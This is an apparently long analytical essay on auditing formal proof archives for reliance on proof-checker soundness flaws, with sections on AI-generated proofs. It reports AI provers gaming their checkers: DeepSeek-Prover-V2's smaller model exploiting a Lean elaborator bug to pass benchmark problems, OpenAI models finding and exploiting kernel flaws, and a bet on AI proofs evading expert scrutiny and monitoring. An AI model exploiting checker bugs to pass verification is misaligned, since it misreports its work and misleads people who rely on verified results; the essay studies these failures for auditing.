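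The argument seems right to me for CompCert, but much of its strength comes from the last condition. People regularly run CompCert on real programs, so a badly wrong theorem about it would tend to show up as a badly compiled program. Nobody can test a theorem about infinite groups this way, so errors in a mathematics library come to light only if a reader notices them or a false theorem eventually causes trouble for someone who uses it.

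The argument also concerns harm, not dependence. The 46 Mizar articles met the first two conditions, since their authors used a flaw by mistake and nobody noticed for years. The articles did no harm because what they proved was true.

Monniaux and Boulmé also report that `coqchk` finds no definition in CompCert for which an author switched off the termination check. Like an axiom report, this result can't reveal a bug in the termination check itself. They note that CompCert makes a few direct calls to one of Coq's fast evaluators, and that its tactics may make others. Developers have found several critical bugs in those evaluators.

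Adams rejects this style of argument in audits. He thinks an auditor should assume bad intentions rather than reason about how unlikely an innocent mistake is. Even when authors are honest, he points out, a large project contains thousands of lines of code that generate proofs automatically. Such code can produce odd terms that no person would type, so it may hit an obscure flaw much more easily than its author would.

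How often honest people hit a flaw seems to depend mostly on how close the steps that trigger it are to ordinary work. To trigger Mizar's exponent flaw, Carneiro had to square a number 32 times in succession, which nobody does by accident, but an author could trigger the import flaw just by deleting one line. Lean's July flaw is more like the exponent flaw, since triggering it took a metaprogram. I expect honest Lean projects to be free of it, but I wouldn't assume that about a flaw in a feature people use every day.

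Paulson said in 2026 that he knew of no practical harm from soundness bugs. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) repeats a similar defence from the days when the prover PVS had many such bugs. The defence is that even a flawed prover checks proofs very critically, and that most mistakes in a system come to light while people are writing its formal specification. Both points are good reasons to use a prover, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether a particular archived proof is valid.

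| Subject | Completed re-check | Failures | Dependence on a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar library | all of it, with Carneiro's checker | 46 articles, and an unstated number after one repair | yes in the 46, unclear in the others |
| Flyspeck | main text only, with HOL Zero and HOL Light | none | none found |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | all of it, with patched Isabelle2014 | not reported | not reported |
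| Mathlib | one export, with the repaired kernel and others | none | none found |
| Coq and propositional extensionality | none reported by Kunčar and Popescu | unknown | unknown |
| CompCert | only for termination checks that someone switched off | none | not tested |
| Paulson's statement | none cited | unknown | unknown |

Only the results for Mizar, Flyspeck and Mathlib come from completed re-checks with published outcomes, and the Flyspeck re-check covered only part of the proof. The Isabelle researchers ran a suitable check but published only the timings. The reassuring claims about Coq, CompCert and soundness bugs in general are based mainly on plausibility and on nobody having reported a problem.

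People may also find that a proof depended on a bug and not report it. When a new release breaks a proof, the maintainer needs to get the library building again, and the quickest way is usually to rewrite the proof without investigating why the old one passed. MetaRocq's repair of a proof that used a bug in the termination check is publicly known only because someone mentioned it in the release notes.

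## What re-checks of AI-generated proofs found

The Mizar authors who relied on a flaw did so through a routine edit, deleting one line. A language model that writes proofs can trigger much more obscure flaws because it makes far more attempts than a person and keeps the ones that pass.

### Why selection changes the odds

An AI prover typically writes many candidate proofs of each theorem and runs them through a checker. If the prover is trained by reinforcement learning, it becomes more likely to write proofs like those the checker accepted, and an invalid proof that passes gets the same reward as a valid one.

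DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, made up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 657 competition problems in a benchmark called PutnamBench, or up to about 673,000 attempts in total. If one attempt in 100,000 happened to trigger a flaw in the proof checker (an invented rate), that many attempts would produce about seven false successes. Someone who wrote a single proof for each problem would have less than a 1% chance of triggering the flaw even once. The false successes would tend to be on the hardest problems, because if the model can't prove a theorem, any proof of it that the checker accepts is invalid.

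Training then makes a model exploit checker bugs more often. Rute (2025) explains in *A better Lean checker* that a model can hit a bug by trying millions of things at random and then learn to repeat whatever worked, without any "devious conscious plan".

The maintainer of SafeVerify, who writes as GasStationManager, recommended that labs use the safest possible checker during training. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, replied that replaying a whole environment is too slow for a training loop. A lab could use a quick check during training and a strict one at the end, but the model would still have learned to write the bad proofs that the strict check removes.

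### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

On 30 April, Jiang (2025) started a forum discussion, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about the model's record score. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance.

`apply?` searches the library and suggests lemmas that might help. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with a `sorry`, which Lean normally warns about. In versions up to 4.12.0, `apply?` used a kind of `sorry` meant for errors that Lean has already reported, so Lean suppressed the messages that should have followed. If the proof also left a universe level undetermined, Lean dropped the theorem without any message. The model's proofs caused this by using `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts sizes of sets to natural numbers.

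The flaw was therefore in the elaborator, and the kernel never received these proofs to check. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0 and apparently judged each proof by the messages Lean printed. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the model, said that version was tested this way and that V2 should use the same mechanism.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that DeepSeek could have run. Building the project would have shown no error. lean4checker would also have passed it, because the theorem was missing from the compiled file. An axiom report would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem didn't exist, rather than listing `sorryAx`.

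Someone would probably have found the gap sooner in a library. As Yury Kudryashov told Rute, nobody notices a theorem that Lean silently drops until someone tries to use it. That may happen within days in a library, but other proofs don't use the solution to a benchmark problem.

On the day Wang Jingting reported the problem, Pietro Monticone tested both sample proofs and confirmed that they were incomplete. Auguste Poiroux did the first re-check of the model's published solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. He ran them in Lean 4.9.0 and reported no issues, but his script relied on Lean's messages, the same mistake DeepSeek had made. Five minutes later, Monticone pointed to a solution that used `apply?`.

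Rex Wang ran axiom reports in Lean 4.9.0 on the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had released, and all but one passed. GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to the same Lean version and got the same result, after moving one valid proof to a machine with more memory.

Wang also re-checked the solutions with the newer Lean 4.19.0, which rejected 73 of them. Most of those failures came from theorems that the library had since renamed, and seven went away when he raised a recursion limit. The re-check found one bad proof and raised dozens of false alarms.

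Lean 4.19.0 also had a separate bug. If a proof used a universe level that did not appear in the theorem's statement, Lean printed an error but left the theorem half-registered. The axiom report then listed no axioms, even if the proof contained `sorry`. Thomas Zhu found this bug while investigating the bad miniF2F proof, which used such a universe level. The bug explains the empty axiom list he mentioned to Wieser. Someone who re-checked that proof in 4.19.0 and read only the axiom report would have accepted it.

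| Results | Reported | After re-checking | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test half | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | none |
| miniF2F, validation half | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 | one proof used the flaw |
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 657 | 47 of 657 | two formal statements were too easy |

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked all 49 proofs with SafeVerify, and they all passed, so the Lean flaw had no effect on the main PutnamBench result. He also compared the formal statements with the original problems and found mistakes in two that made them much easier. After DeepSeek tried the corrected versions, he announced on 3 June that the score had dropped from 49 to 47.

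The smaller of DeepSeek's two models relied on the bug more. The original paper had presented the smaller model's use of `Cardinal.toNat` as a skill that the larger model lacked. According to participants in Jiang's thread, a revision in summer 2025 acknowledged that the smaller model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The revised paper describes this behaviour as "noticeably absent" from the larger model's output.

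DeepSeek removed the bad miniF2F proof from its published solutions, and the large model's score in one category fell from 18 out of 18 to 17. GasStationManager took this as support for the large model having written the proof. That seems a reasonable inference, and DeepSeek could settle it by publishing which model produced each file.

Zhu at first thought the combination of `apply?` and an undetermined universe level was a coincidence. He changed his mind because the small model had introduced `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", in proofs that had no mathematical use for it. The model seems to have learned to do this in training, but finding out when would require DeepSeek's training records.

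### Other audits of AI proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the published miniF2F proofs of three AI provers, checking each proof's axioms against the Mathlib revision that its producer had used. All 438 DeepSeek proofs that remained after DeepSeek removed the bad one passed. Of 197 proofs by Kimina-Prover, 186 passed the strict test, and the other 11 relied on compiled code through `native_decide`. Goedel-Prover-V2 had no proofs to audit, because its "released proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

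These axiom checks would not reveal a kernel flaw. Yang and colleagues also used software to estimate how well DeepSeek's formal statements matched the English problems. It marked 15.2% of the statements in the test half as mismatched. That figure is only an estimate, but it suggests wrong statements are a much bigger problem in these benchmarks than the `apply?` flaw was.

In July 2025 the company Harmonic published Lean solutions to problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions used `native_decide`, so the kernel could not confirm every step. In the thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Niels Voss recalls that Kim Morrison reviewed these uses by hand and concluded that they were fine but a bit scary, because the compiled code generated panics, which are internal errors. Manual review is practical for a handful of proofs but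 not for thousands.

### The Equational Theories project

The Equational Theories project works out which simple algebraic laws imply which others. It has proved 10,657 implications true in Lean and 586,925 false, and programs generated many of the proofs. Soon after the DeepSeek case, Rute (2025) asked in *Checks for correctness* what the project did beyond running lean4checker.

David Renshaw replied that the project automatically checks the axioms of every theorem tagged as a result. Rute had also asked whether anyone confirmed that all 597,582 results reached lean4checker, because a theorem that Lean drops never reaches it. Andrés Goens answered that the project did not yet check even an earlier step. In that step, an ordinary program combined known implications (if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) without proving the resulting ones in Lean.

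The contributors had discussed proving one final theorem that would cover everything, but had not finished it. Shreyas Srinivas recalled that the unfinished version used `native_decide`, so it too would have relied on the compiler.

None of this suggests that any result is wrong, and Rute said he had no particular reason to suspect an error. An easy precaution would be to compare the expected theorems with those that lean4checker replayed. This would catch a dropped theorem, but not a mistake in the program that derives the consequences.

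### OpenAI's bug reports

The kernel fixes of 21 August 2026 drew on work by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. The Lean Language Reference credits him with reporting the cached equality flaw "using their internal models", before an OpenAI agent built the two exploits of it. He also submitted an exploit that the models had generated for the `is_prop` flaw, but the notes don't name the person who found that flaw.

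The notes also don't cover how the models found the equality flaw. Selsam may have asked them to look for bugs in the kernel, or a model may have found it while training on ordinary theorems. The two exploits look deliberate, since the agent produced them after the report. In May 2025, in the thread on DeepSeek's to-do list, GasStationManager had predicted that any model trained by reinforcement learning would use whatever exploits it found, but this was a general warning and not a claim about OpenAI.

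Trail of Bits gave more detail about the string-slicing fault behind its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers found the fault while trying out a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

How the flaw was found matters to anyone auditing OpenAI's proofs. If it came up in a search for bugs, there is no special reason to expect it in the company's other work. If a model hit it in training, the checker may have rewarded the model for similar proofs, which could then appear in anything the model wrote afterwards. The date of the first accepted exploit and the task the model was working on would probably show how the flaw was found.

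### OpenAI's mathematical proofs

In May, an OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem. The company sent the proof to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a companion paper. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results, this time with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the repository contains no `sorry`, extra axioms or `native_decide`, and includes challenge files for comparator.

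The same article describes the change since May as a move from experts reading a proof to "a certificate that re-checks itself", though somebody still has to run the re-check. They also need to use a later kernel, because the ten results came out before the fixes of 21 August, while every stable release of Lean still had the equality and `is_prop` flaws.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) followed on 8 September. It claims that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time if a smooth force acts on it. A group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the argument on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. By this account, the Lean checker did not select the original argument, so the selection problem applies mainly to the formalisation. Mathematicians can also read the written proof, whereas the DeepSeek benchmark solutions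 existed only as Lean code.

The announcement doesn't give the checker version or mention an independent kernel. The instructions in the accompanying repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, specify Lean 4.34.0-rc2 and explain how to check the proofs with comparator. The string-slicing fault was already patched in 4.34.0-rc1. An auditor would need to check which fixes for the August kernel flaws are in rc2, since a release candidate can lack a fix that a lower-numbered release already has. Replaying the proofs with the final 4.34.0 or a later version would make that check unnecessary.

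The Lean Kernel Arena has an entry called "navier-stokes-euler", which appears to be an export of this project. The Arena's maintainers expect checkers to accept it, but they use that expectation to score the checkers, and it doesn't confirm the proof. The independent kernel kiota accepted all of Mathlib but declined this file after 7.28 minutes. The Arena counts declining separately from a wrong answer, so kiota's result is not evidence against the proof. Lean4lean rejected the file, which the Arena counts as lean4lean's mistake. Neither kernel has confirmed the result, and someone should find out which declaration lean4lean rejects and why.

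In October OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. An auditor would need the checker version and an export file for each Lean proof, as well as any record of an independent check or of a re-check after a later fix.

### What producers should keep

Outsiders could re-check DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs within days because the company had published the files and named the Lean version. They had to wait a month to re-check the PutnamBench proofs because only the maintainer had them. A producer should keep the records others need to repeat an audit.

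| Record | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| export file and hash for each proof | replay the proof with any later kernel, without running the model's code |
| exact versions of Lean, Mathlib and any modified tools | work out which flaws the original check was exposed to |
| list of every theorem claimed | notice one that Lean dropped |
| challenge file for each theorem, written separately from the proof | catch a changed statement |
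| memory, time and limits used | tell an unfinished check from a rejection |
| model, number of attempts and checker used in training | judge how likely the search was to find a flaw |
| dated log of re-checks and withdrawals | see which results changed, and why |

The challenge file matters even if nobody is trying to deceive. Rute shows that a file can locally redefine addition as multiplication and then prove what looks like 1 + 0 = 0. The file passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom report because the proof is valid for the redefined symbol.

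Lean's AI formalization leaderboard already runs comparator on each submission automatically. If it keeps the export files, it can recheck them all after every kernel fix.

Publishing everything could spoil the benchmark, because future models may train on the solutions. When Wang uploaded his miniF2F results, Rute asked him not to leave the solutions on GitHub unzipped, and Wang replaced them with a zip file. A producer could instead publish the hashes and give the export files to the benchmark's maintainer, who could pass them to other auditors on request.

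## How much confidence a clean audit gives

After a clean audit, someone may claim that a particular proof did not use the flaw, that no proof in the archive did, or that no proof anywhere did. Each claim needs far more evidence than the one before it, which is easy to overlook.

### Three claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| This proof did not use this flaw | the proof's terms, and a run through a kernel that has the missing check | lost terms, or an incomplete repair |
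| No proof in this archive did | the same for every proof, and a full list of what the archive holds | projects that no longer build |
| No proof anywhere did | the same for every proof that anyone checked with an affected version | no such list exists |

An auditor can often establish the claim about a single proof. The best-documented case is Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the day after the proof's release, certifies both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had built the library and obtained the same export file. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several kernels had accepted the export. Two of those kernels, con-leche and con-ron, have each been proved never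 to accept an invalid proof, as long as set theory is consistent. This evidence therefore protects against both known and undiscovered flaws in the official kernel.

The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among those that had checked the export, but the records of individual runs conflict with this. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in a little over three minutes on 64 threads. The official kernel had accepted every module in a replay of the compiled files, but it was still working through the export on the evening of 20 November, and a report from 22 November described that run as unfinished. The discrepancy hardly matters here because stronger checks had finished. It would matter for a proof with fewer checks, so an auditor should ask for the logs.

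For a whole archive, the auditor needs this kind of evidence for every proof. The Mathlib re-check comes close for one revision of one library. Most archives include projects that no longer build or have lost their proof terms, so the auditor can claim only that none of the proofs they could check used the flaw. The report should give the number of unchecked proofs alongside the clean result.

An audit can't confirm that no proof anywhere is affected by the bug, however many valid proofs it finds. Old versions of the checker still run, so people can add affected proofs after the audit ends. A single affected proof refutes the claim, and for the July flaw in Lean it is already false because the Collatz disproof used that flaw. Users mostly want to know whether any proof they rely on is affected, and they can list those proofs.

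### Counting what an audit misses

Suppose that N proofs exist and a fraction p of them are affected, so that there are Np affected proofs. An audit covers a fraction c of all the proofs and detects a fraction s of the affected proofs it covers. On average it finds Npcs of them, and the number remaining is

$$Np(1 - cs).$$

The same formula works for projects if we count a project as affected when it contains at least one affected proof. Suppose that 0.2% (an invented rate) of the roughly 9,000 GitHub repositories in Lean's count, or 18, are affected. An audit that covers 60% of the projects and detects 90% of the affected ones it covers would miss 18 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or about 8. A perfect test with the same coverage would miss about 7. Raising the coverage to 90% with the original test would reduce the number missed to between 3 and 4. In this example, the auditor gains more from getting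 old projects to build than from improving the test.

The formula assumes that the audit is as likely to cover affected projects as unaffected ones, which is doubtful. Lean's July flaw could only affect a proof through a metaprogram, and projects with many metaprograms probably break most often when Lean changes. If the auditor can't build 15 of the 18 affected projects, the audit covers the other three, finds 2.7 on average and misses about 15.

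### The rule of three

The formula depends on p, which the auditor doesn't know, but a random sample can put an upper limit on it. If a fraction p of all projects are affected and the test is perfect, the chance that n randomly chosen projects all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one hit more than 95% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n.

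Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as evidence that the technique is safe. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, up to 15% of pages could still contain one.

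If the test detects only a fraction s of affected projects, the bound becomes 3/(ns). Here are the results for random samples from 9,000 projects.

| Clean projects in the sample | Bound with a perfect test | Affected projects it allows | Affected projects allowed if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 90 | about 113 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | about 34 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | about 11 |

So 300 clean projects, which might take a small team months to restore and replay, are still compatible with about 90 affected ones. That is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. The rule slightly overstates this limit when the sample is a large part of the archive. For 3,000 clean projects out of 9,000, the rule gives 9, while an exact calculation that assumes a perfect test gives about 7.

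Adding the bounds from separate audits gives an overly pessimistic total. Suppose ten teams divide the archive's 9,000 projects equally, and each checks 30 of its 900 at random. If every check is clean, each team's bound is 10%, or 90 projects, and the ten bounds add up to 900. Pooling the same 300 results gives a bound of 1%, or 90 projects across the whole archive. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because combining its bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

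An auditor may also have relevant knowledge before drawing the sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to include that knowledge in the calculation. Suppose an auditor expects one affected project in 10,000, about as firmly as if that rate came from 10,000 earlier cases. The expected number of affected projects among 9,000 is then 0.90 before the sample and 0.87 after 300 clean results. Nearly all of this auditor's confidence comes from the prior belief, which might rest on knowing that only a metaprogram could trigger the flaw. Relying on such a belief may be reasonable for an archive of human mathematics, but readers should be able to see that the confidence came from there.

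### When s is not a rate

The 3/(ns) bound assumes that detection is independent for each affected project, but a kernel will reject either every exploit of the bug or none of them, depending on whether it has the missing check.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the test catches all the affected proofs and a 20% chance that it catches none, because they all use some variant that the repair missed. The chance of a clean result is then at least 20%, however many affected proofs there are. Because it never falls to 5%, the sample gives no useful upper bound on their number, even if it includes all 9,000 projects. A different kind of check helps to the extent that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

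### When someone chooses where to hide a proof

A random sample from a complete list bounds the fraction of affected projects even if someone placed them deliberately, provided the test can detect them. In practice, an adversary can make the list incomplete and design affected projects that the test misses.

Few audits use a random sample. Auditors tend to start with well-known libraries and projects that build easily, which is predictable. Someone who wants a bad proof to go unnoticed will put it in an obscure package with awkward dependencies, or in a private repository that no auditor has listed. The auditor's 300 clean projects are then no evidence about the package or repository that contains the bad proof. The adversary can also run the auditor's tools in advance and keep only an exploit that passes them, which reduces s to about zero for that exploit.

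Even with a perfect test, a clean random sample only bounds the fraction of projects that contain bad proofs. That doesn't rule out an attack, because an adversary needs only one bad proof that someone relies on. A random sample of 300 projects out of 9,000 has a 3.3% chance of including the project with that proof, and the auditor would have to check 8,550 to have a 95% chance. If someone may have hidden a bad proof deliberately, it makes more sense to check everything that a particular product or theorem depends on than to sample the whole archive.

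### Archives nobody can see

Private work lowers c by an unknown amount. If there were 3,000 private Lean projects and 9,000 public ones, a complete audit of the public projects would cover 75% of the total. Some of the work outside mathematics is used in real systems. For example, Lean's developers report that Amazon uses a formally verified component in a service that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy.

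The owner of a private archive can replay the proofs and publish the result, but outsiders have to trust it. A deleted archive cannot be replayed at all. A deleted proof can still cause harm if a paper or safety certificate cites it, and the only remedy then is to prove the theorem again.

### Flaws nobody has found

Until 2026, Lean's record gave little reason to worry about undiscovered kernel flaws. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that checking with several kernels had worked for many years, with very few soundness bugs found, until AI models became good at finding them. After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and de Moura lists six repairs that followed. Nanoda had caught all of those mistakes, but it shared the `is_prop` flaw, which was found later.

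A verified checker helps more here than another ordinary kernel. Breitner first tried to make a fork of nanoda justify each step in set theory as it ran. The fork checked a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. His later checker, con-leche, has a general proof of correctness instead. If con-leche accepts a proof, neither an unknown bug in the official kernel nor a hole in Lean's logic matters for that proof.

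Trusting a clean audit still requires assuming that set theory is consistent, that con-leche's correctness proof is valid, and that the software and hardware running con-leche behave as that proof assumes. If Lean's kernel checked the proof, a flaw in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through, although an accidental mistake of just the right kind seems very unlikely.

### Faults in the auditing tools

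A script that counts only rejections would record some tool failures as clean results. Three tools that came with Lean 4.36.0 had such failures. The copies of con-leche and con-ron could not handle one of the data types in the Riemann proof, and the copy of lean4lean could not read the older core library. Sutherland recorded the first two as "declined" and the third as "not applicable", and used newer or matching versions instead.

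Auditors can estimate s by planting known bad proofs in the archive. If they plant 50 and the tool flags all 50, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the tool's miss rate, so s is at least 94%. That figure holds only for exploits like the planted ones. If all 50 are variants of the Collatz proof, the test doesn't measure how well the tool catches forged numbers or runtime faults.

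Publishing enough for others to repeat the audit also protects against faulty tools. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, where Alpöge works. The page gives the files, their hashes and the commands, so anyone who distrusts this setup can run the checks on another machine without Claude.

### Theorems too dull to attract scrutiny

The Riemann proof received this attention because the Riemann Hypothesis is famous. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. More than five weeks later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that for many of them nobody had yet systematically done the basic tests, such as compiling the code and comparing the Lean statement with the paper's. The post gives no reason to expect failures, but in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never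 claimed that it did. These papers concern open problems, so an ordinary lemma in a software project is likely to get even less attention.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue against automated proving in general, because mass-produced proofs will always outrun the finite supply of human attention and, in their view, a theorem earns belief only when people read, criticise and absorb it. For an audit, this conclusion seems too strong. A kernel checks a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the same way it checks a lemma about list lengths, and it can check both overnight. Attention is scarce for the work a kernel can't do, which is reading statements and becoming suspicious of a result that every checker has accepted. Such suspicion exposed the Collatz exploit, and it would not have arisen if the theorem had been dull.

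### Why few reports prove little

People who know Lean well have reported few exploits by AI systems. Jason Rute wrote in December 2025 that believable-looking AI proofs exploiting quirks of Lean had been "rare so far". A year later Breitner had "not yet seen" an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions to do so, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. The smaller DeepSeek model fits this view poorly, because it had come to depend on an elaborator bug and nobody is known to have directed it there. Its proofs were invalid even if repeating what training rewarded doesn't count as trying to exploit a bug.

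The more likely it is that an exploit would have been reported, the more confidence a lack of reports gives. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an archive contains an exploit. If a thorough search would find and report an exploit 90% of the time, and it finds none, the chance falls to about 1%. If hardly anyone has looked, so that an exploit would have had only a 5% chance of being reported, the lack of reports lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

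The number of known kernel flaws stayed low for years and jumped in the summer of 2026, when people began to search with better tools. Many of the flaws had been there all along. The number of known exploits in archives may be low because people haven't searched well enough, or because there are hardly any, and we can't tell which from the reports alone.

### A bet on 48 hours of expert attention

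In 2026 two authors, Max and Thomas, published a wager on the discussion site LessWrong about how well expert scrutiny would work. Max has a background in cybersecurity and formal methods, and Thomas writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib. Max wins if all of the following happen:

- Within one year of the post, someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof.
- The proof passes comparator.
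- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it and discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's forum, for example because it claims a significant result.
- Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because it is subtly misspecified or because it exploits a subtle bug or vulnerability in Lean, "construed broadly".

The stake is $256, which the loser pays to a charity of the winner's choice.

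They both expect more soundness bugs, and both expect some AI model to cheat. Max thinks the cheating will get past experts because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He says it may already have happened, if OpenAI's models found any of their kernel bugs while cheating in training. A model that has learned to get past both the kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool many people too. He also draws on experience in security, where attacks have come from places nobody thought to defend. Rowhammer, for instance, changes data in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells.

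Thomas argues that a bad proof must pass every check to go unnoticed, and experts can devise new checks as needed. The malformed data type in the Collatz proof, for instance, fails his test of printing a declaration and elaborating it again, and it causes an error when someone inspects it in Lean's interactive display. The code needed to tamper with Lean is distinctive, and disguising it takes more code that is just as distinctive. Experts can also examine the export file without risk. Finally, he argues that Lean has a finite number of places to hide an exploit, that this number does not grow as models become more capable, and that the community collectively understands almost all of them.

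Thomas's examples come from an exploit that people already knew was bad, which makes it much easier to choose the right test. Large proofs are also harder to audit, and he admits that a small exploit inside an enormous proof worries him. The official kernel apparently could not finish reading the export of the Riemann proof in 48 hours. But con-leche needed only minutes, and an exploit of a kernel bug should not get past a verified checker.

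So Max has a better chance with a misspecified statement. Comparator can't catch a mistake in the challenge file. For the Riemann Hypothesis, experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib beforehand. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the Xena post puts the essential definitions at about 5,600 lines, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Thomas admits that he analyzes this kind of attack in little depth.

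The terms of the bet don't specify when the 48 hours begin, which optional kernels comparator must run, or whether the discovery must also fall within the year. Thomas would still win in the worst case, where a flawed proof is accepted and nobody ever discovers the flaw. The bet also covers only theorems that two experts have taken an interest in.

No proof known by early December 2026 seems to meet the terms. The Collatz disproof came before the wager, and Max himself says anyone who reviewed it could see it was cheating. The nearest later candidate is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so the Lean check does not verify the written argument. But the Lean proof could still establish the theorem by a different route. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s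 approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two distinct proofs. Unless someone finds a fault in the Lean version, it doesn't count as flawed under the wager.

The bet appears to be open. The post mentions Breitner's lean-inductive-models, which he announced on 17 August 2026, so the bet's year cannot end before August 2027.
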